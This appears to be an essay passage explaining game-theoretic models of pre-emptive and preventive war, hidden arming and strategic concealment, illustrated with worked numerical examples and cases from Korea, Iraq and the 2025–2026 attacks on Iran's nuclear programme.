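Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, model two countries that don't know whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A bad enough reading of the situation makes attack a country's best choice whatever its rival does, but no reading does the same for cooperation. The reasoning for attack therefore extends from the worst readings to all the others, and in the only equilibrium both countries always attack.

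The result holds only if each country with a good reading thinks it likely enough that the other's reading is worse. With symmetric errors that chance is one half, and the condition is met exactly when mutual defection is risk-dominant. But if good readings are rare, a country that gets one should suspect that the other's is worse, so cooperation can collapse even where it is risk-dominant. Acharya and Ramsay conclude that risk dominance has a special role in van Damme and Carlsson's model because the information there is symmetric.

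According to *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, adding players or actions still leaves only one outcome as the noise vanishes, provided each player's incentive to act rises with the others' actions. But that outcome can depend on fine details of the noise. These games also assume that the list of players is known, which Dam rejects.

Public information can bring back several equilibria. Suppose both sides also see a published estimate of q, perhaps based on a televised missile test, with a typical error of 0.1. A condition derived by Morris and Shin implies that there is only one equilibrium if the private estimates have typical errors of 0.02. With private errors of 0.05, still only half the public error, there can be several. For example, if the published estimate is 0.45, there is one equilibrium in which each side attacks when its combined estimate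 of q is above about 0.83, and another in which the threshold is about 0.07.

Even when there is only one equilibrium, public news changes the threshold for attacking much more than it changes each side's own estimate. With private errors of 0.02, raising the published figure from 0.45 to 0.55 raises each side's estimate by only about 0.004. But it lowers the estimate at which each side attacks from 0.45 to about 0.35, because each side takes the news as a sign of how alarmed the other is.

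Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955 would have let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air, so that each could check that the other was not preparing an attack. The Soviet government refused, arguing that the photographs could help someone plan one. Both positions make sense in the model, because shared pictures can help two sides coordinate on restraint but can also raise q by revealing targets.

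### Predatory and pre-emptive motives

The strike game takes the weapons as given. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) asked how acquiring more weapons on both sides affects peace. In each period, two armed groups choose between peace and attack. If both choose peace, each earns b and the game continues. Any attack starts a war, and the game ends with fixed payoffs.

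| | Other stays peaceful | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful | V | S |
| Attack | F | W |

V is the value of permanent peace, b/(1 − δ), where δ is how much a payoff next period is worth compared with the same payoff now. F is the payoff from launching a surprise attack, W from a war that both sides start at the same time, and S from suffering a surprise attack, with F > W > S.

The predatory motive is F − V, the gain from attacking a group that would have stayed peaceful. The pre-emptive motive is W − S, the gain from attacking a group that is about to attack.

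With complete information, both groups know all the payoffs, and each knows that the other does. Peace is then possible whenever F is no larger than V. W and S make no difference, because in a peaceful equilibrium nobody expects an attack.

Strategic risk arises if the benefit of peace varies a little from period to period and each group sees it with a small error of its own. As the variation and the errors shrink towards zero, peace between equal groups survives only if:

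V > F + (W − S)

If a rival is equally likely to attack or stay peaceful, staying peaceful is worth (V + S)/2 and attacking is worth (F + W)/2. Peace is risk dominant when the first value is larger. Peace is always harder to sustain than it would be with complete information. The loss from a surprise attack affects the outcome even when observation errors are so small that surprise attacks almost never happen.

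### Why more weapons can first harm peace and then help it

With complete information, more weapons on both sides always help peace, because they make war more destructive and so reduce F. Under strategic risk, more weapons also change W − S, the pre-emptive motive. If they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than they hurt anyone else, the pre-emptive motive can grow faster than the predatory motive shrinks.

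Suppose, for example, that the groups are fighting over a prize worth 16, and each group's expected share equals its share of the effective weapons. Whoever attacks first fights as if it had 1.5 times its weapons, and the victim as if it had half. A surprise attacker therefore expects three quarters of the prize if the groups are equally armed. Each group also suffers damage from the effective weapons used against it. One to four weapons cause damage equal to their number, but six cause 16, twelve cause 19 and eighteen cause 20. Peace is worth 2 per period and δ is 0.9, so V is 20.

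When each side has four weapons, a surprise attacker has six effective weapons against the victim's two. The attacker expects 12 of the prize and suffers damage of 2, so F is 10. The victim expects 4 and suffers damage of 16, so S is −12.

| Weapons on each side | 2 | 4 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (surprise attack) | 11 | 10 | −4 |
| W (both attack at once) | 6 | 4 | −11 |
| S (victim of surprise) | 1 | −12 | −16 |
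| Pre-emptive motive, W − S | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| F + (W − S) | 16 | 26 | 1 |
| Peace with complete information (V = 20) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peace under strategic risk (V = 20) | Yes | No | Yes |

Going from two weapons to four barely reduces the temptation to attack, but makes being attacked by surprise disastrous. With twelve, everyone suffers terribly whoever starts the war, so there is little to gain from starting it. Chassang and Padro i Miquel compare having four weapons to having semi-automatic guns, and having twelve to having nuclear weapons.

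Mid-sized arsenals are dangerous in this example because damage jumps between four weapons and six. If damage rose in proportion to weapons, F + (W − S) would stay at 16 however many weapons the groups had. Peace at twelve weapons also depends on the victim being able to hit back. If a surprise attack destroyed all of the victim's weapons, F would be 16, W would still be −11 and S would be −20. The total would then be 25, and peace would fail under strategic risk.

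The published article, *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010), also reports that weapons can have this non-monotonic effect. In a different model, *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds a non-monotonic relationship between the cost of conflict and its probability.

Strategic risk differs from ordinary distrust. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) analyse a game in which each side may be a bad type that always attacks, and both sides know how likely this is. With the payoffs for four weapons, peace is an equilibrium as long as each side's chance of being bad is at most 38%. Under strategic risk, peace fails with the same payoffs even if neither side can be bad.

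### Unequal strength and shields

With complete information, making one side stronger can only harm peace, because it raises that side's payoff from attacking. Under strategic risk, unequal strength can also reduce the fear of being attacked. The weaker side does almost as badly when both sides attack at once as when it is surprised, so it has little reason to pre-empt, and the stronger side has less reason to fear an attack.

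When the two sides differ, peace survives if the product of their V − F values is larger than the product of their pre-emptive motives. With four weapons each, the first product is 10 × 10 = 100 and the second is 16 × 16 = 256, so peace fails. If one side has twelve weapons and the other still has four, the products are 7.6 × 28 = 213 and 16 × 3.4 = 54, so peace survives.

The weaker side still needs some weapons. Suppose peace were worth only 15. A group with twelve weapons would expect 12.4 from a surprise attack on a neighbour with four, so peace would narrowly survive. Against an unarmed neighbour, it would expect the whole prize of 16 and would attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel therefore warn against equalizing forces for its own sake but do not recommend disarming the weaker side.

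A shield such as a missile defence also makes two sides unequal. In a related paper on defensive weapons, Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that these weapons limit retaliation. With complete information, this makes attack more tempting for the side that has the shield. Under strategic risk, however, the shield also weakens one motive for attacking, because a side that can survive a surprise attack has less need to pre-empt one.

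### What a promise of intervention does

Peacekeepers who arrive before any fighting remove the gain from a surprise attack, but late arrivals may do harm because they spare the attacker the rest of a painful war. With complete information, the best policy for peace when immediate intervention is impossible is to commit never to intervene.

Under strategic risk, a promise to end the war also limits how much a victim can lose, which weakens the motive to pre-empt. Suppose that in a given period of fighting, a first attacker would get f, a side in a simultaneous war would get w, and a victim would get s. Ending the war just before that period, instead of just after it, helps peace if f + w − s is larger than what each side would get from the settlement.

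Suppose the settlement gives each side 1 per period, and f and w are both zero. If the victim is still suffering badly, with s at −3, the sum is 3 and the earlier intervention helps. If the victim has recovered and is hitting back, with s at −0.5, the sum is only 0.5 and the earlier intervention makes peace harder to sustain.

A promise of late intervention is therefore most useful when a first strike leaves a lasting advantage. When victims can recover and retaliate, the prospect of a long war does more to deter an attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel leave out the cost of intervening and the lives it might save, so their result concerns only whether war starts.

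### Whether leaders reason this way

No cabinet works through endless rounds of eliminating strategies, but Morris and Shin argue that players can reach the same choice more simply. In a two-player game, each assumes the other is equally likely to choose either action and picks the better response. This makes the theory less demanding, but a government whose rival has held back for decades would have little reason to assume even odds of an attack. Both sides have also seen that record, and public information of this kind can support more than one equilibrium.

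According to *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, experiments strongly support the theory's way of selecting an equilibrium. However, the players in such experiments do not risk destruction or decide under the pressure of a military crisis. Morris and Shin also cite indirect evidence that shared knowledge matters outside the laboratory. The economist Michael Chwe found that advertisers who pay extra for very large audiences, such as the Super Bowl's, tend to sell products that people prefer to buy when others do.

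The evidence on weapons is weaker. Chassang and Padro i Miquel start from two widely held views, that nuclear weapons helped to prevent direct war between the superpowers and that semi-automatic weapons fuel civil wars in Africa. They designed their model to reconcile these views, so the views can't also be used to test it. People also buy guns where they already expect fighting, which would link guns to war even if guns had no effect on the decision to attack. Testing the model would require a case in which weapons became much more dangerous to the victims of surprise attacks for reasons unrelated to the conflict.

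## Attacking a rival before it grows stronger

A side that wants a secure second strike needs time to build one. Until the work is finished, it is no better protected than before, and its rival can see that it will be safer later. The rival may therefore respond to the buildup itself, possibly with a preventive attack.

The side growing stronger would usually rather make concessions than be attacked, and its rival would usually rather accept them than fight. A theory of preventive war therefore has to explain why the two sides don't settle.

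### Why fight when a deal would be cheaper

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) illustrated the puzzle of why rivals fight with two parties dividing $100. If they cannot agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. A fight is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each on average. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

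Suppose side A would win a war with probability p, and that fighting would cause losses of c_A to side A and c_B to side B, measured as shares of the prize. Both sides then prefer peace if A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B, which is called the bargaining range. The range exists because war causes these losses, and it widens as they grow.

The sides can fail to see the range if they disagree about who would win. If both are sure of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 will satisfy them both. Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would not disagree like this, so each must know something the other doesn't, and something must stop them from sharing it. Before the war of 1904, many Russian leaders had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Japan could not persuade them by announcing that its forces were good, because they had no reason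 to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objected that information problems alone can't explain war. In the 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions to find out. War became more likely as Britain learned more, because Hitler wanted more than it was willing to give.

In other cases both sides can see a good bargain but cannot trust each other to keep it. Suppose whoever attacks first in the $100 game wins three times in four. A surprise attack is then worth 0.75 × 100 − 20 = $55. An even split is still better for both than the war they can expect, but no split gives both $55, so at least one will always be tempted to break the deal. Powell treats this as a sudden shift in power, because a party that chooses to talk gives the other a chance to strike first, and its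 own odds of winning drop at that moment.

### Powell's condition for preventive war

Slower shifts in power can have the same effect. Suppose two states divide 100 in every round, and a payoff next round is worth 0.9 of the same payoff now. The whole stream of payoffs is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. Either state can start a war, which gives the winner the whole stream permanently but destroys a fifth of it. The rising state would win a war today with probability 0.3, and a war in any later round with probability 0.7.

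If they fight today, the declining state expects 0.7 × 800 = 560 and the rising state 240. To prevent a war, the rising state has to offer the other at least 560. It can hand over all 100 in this round. But from the next round it will be able to get 560 by fighting, so nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less. That leaves at most 440 for the other side, and the best credible offer is:

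100 + 0.9 × (1,000 − 560) = 496

The declining state attacks because 560 is more than 496. Both states would be better off if the rising one could commit to giving up 600 and keeping 400, but it has no way to do so.

Powell's general condition uses M₁ and M₂ for what the rising and declining states can each secure by fighting, B for the value of the whole stream and δ for the weight on the next round. War follows when:

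δM₁(next round) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left side measures how much power is about to shift, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 0.9 × 560 − 240 = 264 and the saving is 1,000 − 800 = 200. If the rising state's chance of winning rose only to 0.5, the shift would be 120, and a deal would be possible.

When both states are very patient, the condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the probability of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. If war would destroy a fifth, Δ has to exceed 25 percentage points, and if it would destroy half, no shift is large enough. This gives a government a reason to attack before its rival has nuclear weapons that can survive a strike, and very little reason to attack afterwards.

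The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the same rise from 0.3 to 0.7 took three rounds, the rising state could hand over everything in each of those rounds before its position changed. That offer would be worth 100 + 90 + 81 + 0.729 × 440, or about 592, to the declining state, which would accept it.

### The peace that a declining state fears

The declining state in the example fights to avoid a peaceful settlement after the shift that would leave it with at most 44 of every 100. It doesn't expect to be attacked. Fearon applies this reasoning to the 1991 war over Kuwait. He argues that even if Iraq had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had a great deal of bargaining power because the United States depended on oil.

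If a state would go to war to stop a rival from growing stronger, the rival can prevent the war by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon suggests that European powers once did something similar when they let their neighbours take compensating territory. But what the rival gives away may itself be a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

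Powell also describes a motive for attacking that requires no shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival forever, but only by paying for a large army every year. If that costs more than a war that might remove the threat, the state may prefer war. Eisenhower considered this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the endless cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union could drive the United States to war or into dictatorship. The United States did not attack and kept paying to deter the Soviet Union.

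Germany's leaders in 1914 feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia could have promised not to use its future strength against Austria in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. But Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and he thinks the fear mainly made them more willing to risk war.

### When nobody can see whether the rival is arming

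In these models power shifts by itself, as it might through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from a state's decision to arm. If that decision is perfectly visible, there is no war. In the example above, a state that openly started to arm would be attacked and left with 240, minus what it had spent on weapons. It would get at least 240 by not arming, so it would not arm.

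When arming can go undetected, a state may hope to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. A small game shows how, with numbers chosen for illustration:

1. The rival secretly decides whether to arm. Arming costs it 10, and a finished weapon would be worth 60 to it.
2. The government looks for proof. If the rival is arming, it finds proof with probability s. If the rival is not arming, there is nothing to find.
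3. The government decides whether to strike. A strike costs the government 20 and the rival 40, and it ends any weapons programme.
4. If the rival has armed and the government has not struck, the rival gets its weapon and the government loses 100.

The government always strikes if it has proof of a hidden programme, because 20 is less than 100. Without proof, it strikes if it thinks the chance of a programme is above 20%.

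Suppose first that the government strikes only when it has proof. Arming is then worth 60(1 − s) − 40s − 10 = 50 − 100s to the rival. If s is above one half, this is negative, so the rival doesn't arm and there is no war.

If s is below one half, the rival would arm against a government that waited for proof. But if the rival were certain to arm, the government would strike without proof, making arming pointless. If the rival were certain not to arm, the government would have no reason to strike without proof. In equilibrium, therefore, both sides randomize. The rival arms just often enough to make the government indifferent between striking and waiting when it finds no proof, and the government strikes without proof just often enough to make the rival indifferent about arming.

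| Chance of finding proof (s) | Rival arms | Government strikes if it finds no proof | Any strike | Strike on an unarmed rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 83% | 83% | 67% |
| 20% | 24% | 75% | 76% | 57% |
| 40% | 29% | 50% | 56% | 35% |
| Above 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At s = 20%, three in four strikes hit a rival that was not arming. The government reads the evidence correctly and knows that a strike without proof will be a mistake four times in five, but a one-in-five chance of losing 100 is as bad as the certain loss from striking.

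Better intelligence reduces the number of strikes at every level, but it does not steadily reduce arming. When s rises from 20% to 40%, the government becomes more willing to wait and the rival becomes slightly more likely to arm. The rival stops arming only when the chance of detection is high enough that arming is not worth the risk against a government that waits for proof.

The government makes more mistaken strikes when striking does it less harm. If a strike reduced the government's payoff by 10 instead of 20, a 10% suspicion would be enough to justify one. At s = 20%, the chance of an attack on an unarmed rival would rise from 57% to 66%. By contrast, if a strike stopped the programme only half the time, the rival would always arm and the government would always strike, so there would always be a war, but never because the government was mistaken about the rival's programme.

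The invasion of Iraq in 2003 resembles the game's mistaken strikes. The American government said Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors working in the country had not found proof of this. After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme.

### Replies and later models

Uncertainty can also make preventive war less likely. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Preventive wars still happen, but less often than earlier models predict. The example with the rising state suggests one reason. If the rising state's chance of winning might either jump to 0.7 or stay at 0.3, it can credibly offer more on average, because it may never become strong enough to break its word. The declining state should then attack only if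 it thinks the jump is more than about 78% likely.

A government watching a foreign weapons programme is usually unsure both whether the rival will grow stronger and whether it is secretly arming. The first doubt favours waiting, but the second can lead to an attack.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 reply to Fearon, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Many pairs of rivals have private information and can't make binding promises, yet most of them are at peace. On this view, we can't explain why one particular crisis ended in war, because the outcome was a matter of chance.

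Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that the theory explains why a declining state would start a war, but not how fighting solves its problem unless one side is wiped out. In Powell's example, the war settles everything for good. But if the loser survives and can start growing again, the winner will face the same decision later.

### The attacks on Iran's nuclear programme

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the fighting, which stopped after 12 days. A second war began on 28 February 2026. These attacks are a good test of the theory because international inspectors had recorded much of what the attackers could and could not see.

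Before the first attack, the uranium stockpile was the best-known part of Iran's nuclear programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Weapons use uranium enriched to about 90%, and enriching it to 60% takes most of the work needed to reach that level.

Inspectors could not observe other parts of the programme. In June 2022 Iran removed the monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 nuclear agreement. The IAEA (2025) reports that it then lost track of how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran was making and how many it had. The agency does not expect to be able to reconstruct that record. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit the next day. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA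 unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that the bombing prevented the visit and that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

Nobody outside Iran could observe whether its leaders had decided to build a nuclear weapon. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence told Congress that US agencies believed Iran was not building one. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced Israel's attack on Iran, he said Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons and might have a bomb within months. Iran has always said its nuclear programme is peaceful.

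The bombing completely destroyed one of Iran's three operating enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). President Trump said repeatedly that the programme had been obliterated. But inspectors have not been able to check what happened to the uranium, and by November 2025 they had visited none of the seven nuclear facilities that the attacks had hit.

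Iran signed an agreement in Cairo in September 2025 that would have let inspectors return, but told the IAEA on 20 November that the agreement was no longer valid. On 27 February 2026, the day before the second war began, the IAEA told its member states that it could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile. The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that the agency also could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium.

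After three months of that war, the agency's overall assessment of the programme had not changed much, Shafaq News reported in June 2026. If Iran still had all the uranium it had declared, and enriched it further, it would have enough for about ten weapons. In July Trump declared a ceasefire agreement over, and American forces struck again. In November the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency could not tell where the material was or what had happened to it, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The attackers also seem to lack information. Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran’s nuclear program despite Trump’s claims* (2026) reports that the United States was offering up to $20 million for it.

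### How well the theory fits

A nuclear weapon would have caused the kind of large, sudden shift in power that Powell's condition describes, and Iran had no way to guarantee that it would not use its new power. It could instead have given up its enriched uranium. In a speech reported by Sada El-Balad on 5 December 2026, Trump said that Iran had reached the threshold of a weapon and had refused all mediation aimed at getting it to hand the uranium over. But a promise not to attack Iran after it did so would have been equally hard to enforce, and Iran would have had less to bargain with and less hope of ever deterring an attack.

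Trump justified the attack by saying that an Iranian weapon would have destroyed the Middle East. That is a fear of being attacked, whereas the fear in Fearon's model is of having to accept a worse peace. Trump may have had both motives. Public speeches are poor evidence of motive, since a threatened massacre is an easier justification for war than a loss of bargaining power.

The hidden-arming game explains some things that Powell's model does not. For years Iran stopped short of building a nuclear weapon, as a state should if it expects open arming to bring an attack, but it was attacked anyway. One possible reason is that outsiders could see its uranium but not its intentions. Another is that attacking Iran had become less dangerous. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally on Israel's border, and damaged Iran's air defences. In the game, when a strike becomes less dangerous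 for the attacker, attacks are more likely to hit a rival that isn't arming.

It is still unknown whether the attack of June 2025 was a mistake in this sense. Iran was enriching uranium to a level with little civilian use, so the attackers had evidence, whereas the government in the game sometimes attacks without any. Trump's later threats come closer to attacking without evidence. Rai (2026), in *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*, quotes him as saying in November that the United States would "absolutely" hit this underground site if it attacked again, although it had not seen any real activity there.

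The theory fits worst after the first strike. In the game, a strike ends the programme, but in Iran it led to a second war eight months later and more strikes after that, the difficulty that Leventoğlu and Slantchev identified. The bombing also left the attackers with less information, and in the table a fall in the chance of detection from 40% to 20% raises the chance of a strike from 56% to 76%. An attack can also make the rival value a weapon more. If that value rose from 60 to 80, the government would need a 58% chance of detection, up from 50%, to deter arming without striking blindly.

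Iran's government blames the attacks for the loss of inspections. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November 2026 that inspectors would not return to the sites until the war had ended permanently. He suspected that their real purpose was to find out how well American weapons had worked. If Iran has no weapons programme, inspections would help show that, but they would also reveal to an attacker what is still standing. CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reported that month that Trump had suggested he would give Iran until the new year to agree to a deal. On 5 December he threatened another strike if it did not.

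## When hiding pays and when it backfires

Iran's government may make the next air strike less accurate but more likely by keeping inspectors out. Concealment can make an attack more or less likely, depending on what a side hides and why its rival might attack.

| What a party hides | How hiding it can prevent an attack | How hiding it can bring one on |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or location | The rival has nothing to aim at | The party can't deter anyone, and may look like an ambusher if a rival finds it |
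| Strength | The rival sees no growing threat to forestall | The party looks like an easy target |
| Weakness | A rival that attacks only the weak may hold back | A rival that fears a secret weapon may attack to stop it |
| Intentions | The victim of a planned attack doesn't pre-empt it | Peaceful parties can't show that they are peaceful |

A party planning an attack has good reason to hide it. A peaceful party gains nothing by hiding its intentions, but it suffers because others can hide theirs. If an attacker could move its fuel trucks unseen, its neighbours could no longer take an empty road as a sign that they were safe.

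### Hiding one's existence

In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou considers a civilization that nobody has found yet and that can either broadcast or stay silent. The choice depends on these quantities:

- λR and λH, the chance that others detect it if it reveals itself or hides
- ρD and ρ0, its chance of extinction once detected and while undetected
- B, the benefit of open contact, such as trade
- C, the cost of hiding
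- M, the loss from extinction

The two options are worth:

- revealing: −[λRρD + (1 − λR)ρ0]M + B
- hiding: −[λHρD + (1 − λH)ρ0]M − C

Subtracting one from the other shows that hiding is better when:

(λR − λH)(ρD − ρ0)M > B + C

The left side is the extra chance of detection, times the extra danger that detection brings, times the loss from extinction. The right side is what a civilization gives up by hiding.

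Suppose that broadcasting raises the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, and that an undetected civilization has a 1% chance of extinction. If 10% of civilizations are hostile and strikes succeed 70% of the time, detection brings at least a 7% chance of extinction, even if all the others hold back. The left side is then 0.4 × 0.06 × M, or 0.024M. Hiding is better unless B and C together exceed 2.4% of M.

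The case for hiding needs weaker assumptions than the case for striking. It requires only that some civilizations are hostile, strikes sometimes work, broadcasting makes detection more likely and M is large. If strikes succeed only four times in ten, restraint is the risk-dominant choice after contact, but hiding is still the better choice as long as B and C total less than 1.2% of M. Unlike the strike threshold, this condition depends heavily on M. A civilization that hides lowers its risk of extinction and loses only B and C, so for any fixed B and C, hiding is better if M is large enough.

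Hiding is worth much less to a civilization that can't hide well. If others would detect it 45% of the time even when it hid, the left side falls to 0.3% of M. If everyone could verify that nobody was hostile, being detected would do no harm, and revealing itself would be better than hiding.

Ou's formula also assigns the same risk after detection to a civilization that announced itself and one that was caught hiding. But being caught hiding could be more dangerous, because the finder may suspect an ambush. With the figures above, a civilization that broadcasts has a 4% chance of extinction. One that hides is five times less likely to be found, but its chance of extinction is still higher than 4% if getting caught brings more than a 31% chance of destruction. A display of strength can also make a visible party safer than a hidden one.

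### Hiding weakness

A country without powerful weapons may want its enemies to think it has them. In an earlier model by the economist Joel Sobel, where each country's strength is fixed, doubt about that strength protects weak countries and frustrates strong ones that want to attack them. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, let the weak country decide whether to arm, and found that doubt can then benefit both sides.

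In their model, a small country can pay for a weapons programme that may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. The big power facing it has one of three kinds of leader. Doves never attack, hawks attack whether or not the small country is armed, and opportunists attack only if they think it is probably unarmed.

A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows the trade-off. Half of the possible leaders are doves and half are opportunists. The small country loses 100 if it is attacked, or 50 if it has weapons to defend itself. A programme costs 5 and succeeds half the time. An opportunist gains 1 by attacking an unarmed country and loses 3 by attacking an armed one, compared with leaving it alone.

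If inspectors reveal everything, a country that doesn't try to arm faces an even chance of attack and an expected loss of 50. Trying to arm halves the chance of attack but adds a loss of 5, for a total expected loss of 30, so the country always tries.

If inspectors stay out, opportunists are indifferent about attacking when the chance that the country has weapons is one in four. A programme succeeds half the time, so in equilibrium the country tries to arm half the time. The country is indifferent about trying when the chance of attack is 20%, because a programme then reduces its expected loss by 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = 5, which equals the programme's cost.

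| | With inspections | Without inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Country tries to arm | 100% | 50% |
| Country is armed | 50% | 25% |
| Big power attacks | 25% | 20% |
| Big power attacks an armed country | 0% | 5% |
| Country's expected loss | 30 | 20 |

Doves also prefer the right-hand column because the country is less likely to be armed. Opportunists prefer it if they lose more than 2 from living with an armed neighbour. But one attack in four hits an armed country, which a better-informed opportunist would have left alone. In the full model, such mistakes can be frequent enough for the small country to prefer inspections.

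Baliga and Sjöström find that the value of doubt depends on the cost of weapons. If weapons are so expensive that the country wouldn't arm even with inspections, the big power gains nothing by allowing doubt. If weapons are very cheap, the country will probably arm anyway, and at least some opportunists would rather know whether it has. At costs between these extremes, every kind of leader does better without inspections.

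When weapons are cheap enough for leaders to disagree about inspections, what they say can affect whether the country arms. Some opportunists demand inspections and accept that this makes the country more likely to arm. Hawks and doves both speak softly, because they would like the country to stay unarmed and the result of an inspection would not change what they do. If there are too many hawks relative to doves, soft words no longer reassure anyone, and this pattern of communication breaks down.

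A country that does get weapons has its own reason to keep quiet about them. In the model, a few leaders are dangerous enough to pass weapons to terrorists, and inspectors can't tell who they are. If a country unexpectedly reveals its weapons, the big power may conclude that it faces such a leader and attack. A North Korean vice minister once warned visiting American scientists that the United States might act against the North if they reported that it already had nuclear weapons. Israel may avoid sanctions and a regional arms race by never confirming that it has nuclear weapons.

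Iraq had chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and Baliga and Sjöström note that Saddam Hussein seems to have chosen ambiguity both times. When he told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage Iraq's enemies to attack. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the American response to his refusal to readmit inspectors.

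Iraq had two enemies with opposite reasons to attack. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) models this problem with one adversary that attacks a weak country and another that pre-empts a country developing a strong military. Whether ambiguity is an equilibrium depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. Doubt about Iraq's military strength may have held Iran back, but it also helped the American government argue for war.

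Hiding weakness can protect a country or expose it to attack, depending on what its enemy wants. Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist would attack a country it knew to be unarmed, so doubt protects the country. In the hidden-arming game, the government gains nothing by attacking an unarmed rival and does so only when it is unsure whether the rival is armed.

A country that creates doubt about its weapons may be unable to remove that doubt later. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and declared that it had no banned weapons, but the American government treated gaps in the declaration as further signs of concealment. Some of those gaps were hard to fill because Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons in 1991 without keeping full records. Historians still disagree about how much of the later ambiguity was deliberate.

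### Hiding strength

A strong country may pretend to be weak while it is still bargaining. Showing its strength should get it a better offer from its rival, but Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, points out that if the talks fail, the country would rather have its rival believe that it is weak.

Suppose two sides are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. The strong side wins a war 70% of the time if its rival is prepared, and 90% of the time if it achieves surprise. If it shows its strength, its rival needs to offer only $70 − $20 = $50 to avoid a war. If it hides its strength, it gets an offer meant for a weak opponent, refuses it, and expects $90 − $20 = $70 from a surprise attack. Its rival has an expected loss of $10, and would have paid more to avoid the war. But the strong side can't ask for $70 by describing its planned surprise, because the rival would then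 prepare for it. The strong side would have no reason to hide if its rival were willing to concede more than $70 to an opponent that looked strong.

Slantchev's main example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. After American-led forces had destroyed the North Korean army, the United States had to decide whether to unify the country. It consulted allies, flew reconnaissance missions and studied the Chinese press, and concluded that China would not intervene. In late November, Slantchev notes, the United States estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea. China had more than 300,000 troops there. Schelling found this secrecy hard to explain, because it gave China "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence".

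China had tried to deter the United States with words. In early October its premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed into the North, but American officials dismissed this as a bluff. A visible army on the border would have been harder to dismiss, but American aircraft could have bombed it. The case fits Slantchev's argument, though Chinese leaders may have stopped bargaining by the time they sent the troops, and an army about to fight has reason to hide anyway.

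*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) starts with two rivals who have no secrets, whereas theories of war usually assume they already do. Each side buys weapons, and then they bargain. If each could predict exactly what the other had bought, they could always agree on a deal that reflected their strength and avoid war. But then either side could secretly buy fewer weapons, save the money and get the same deal. The other side would expect this and demand more, which would make buying weapons worthwhile again.

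Meirowitz and Sartori find that no predictable level of arms is stable, so both sides have an incentive to keep each other guessing, even though some guesses will be wrong and lead to war. This would explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and why they so often disagree about who is stronger. It also means that when secret information causes a war, the states involved may have chosen to create that secrecy.

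### Which weapons to reveal, and when to use the others

A tank still works after the enemy has heard about it, but some weapons depend on secrecy. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if the country is attacked, but has not yet told anyone about it. That machine would have worked just as well if the Soviet Union had announced it, whereas announcing many real secret weapons would allow the enemy to defend against them.

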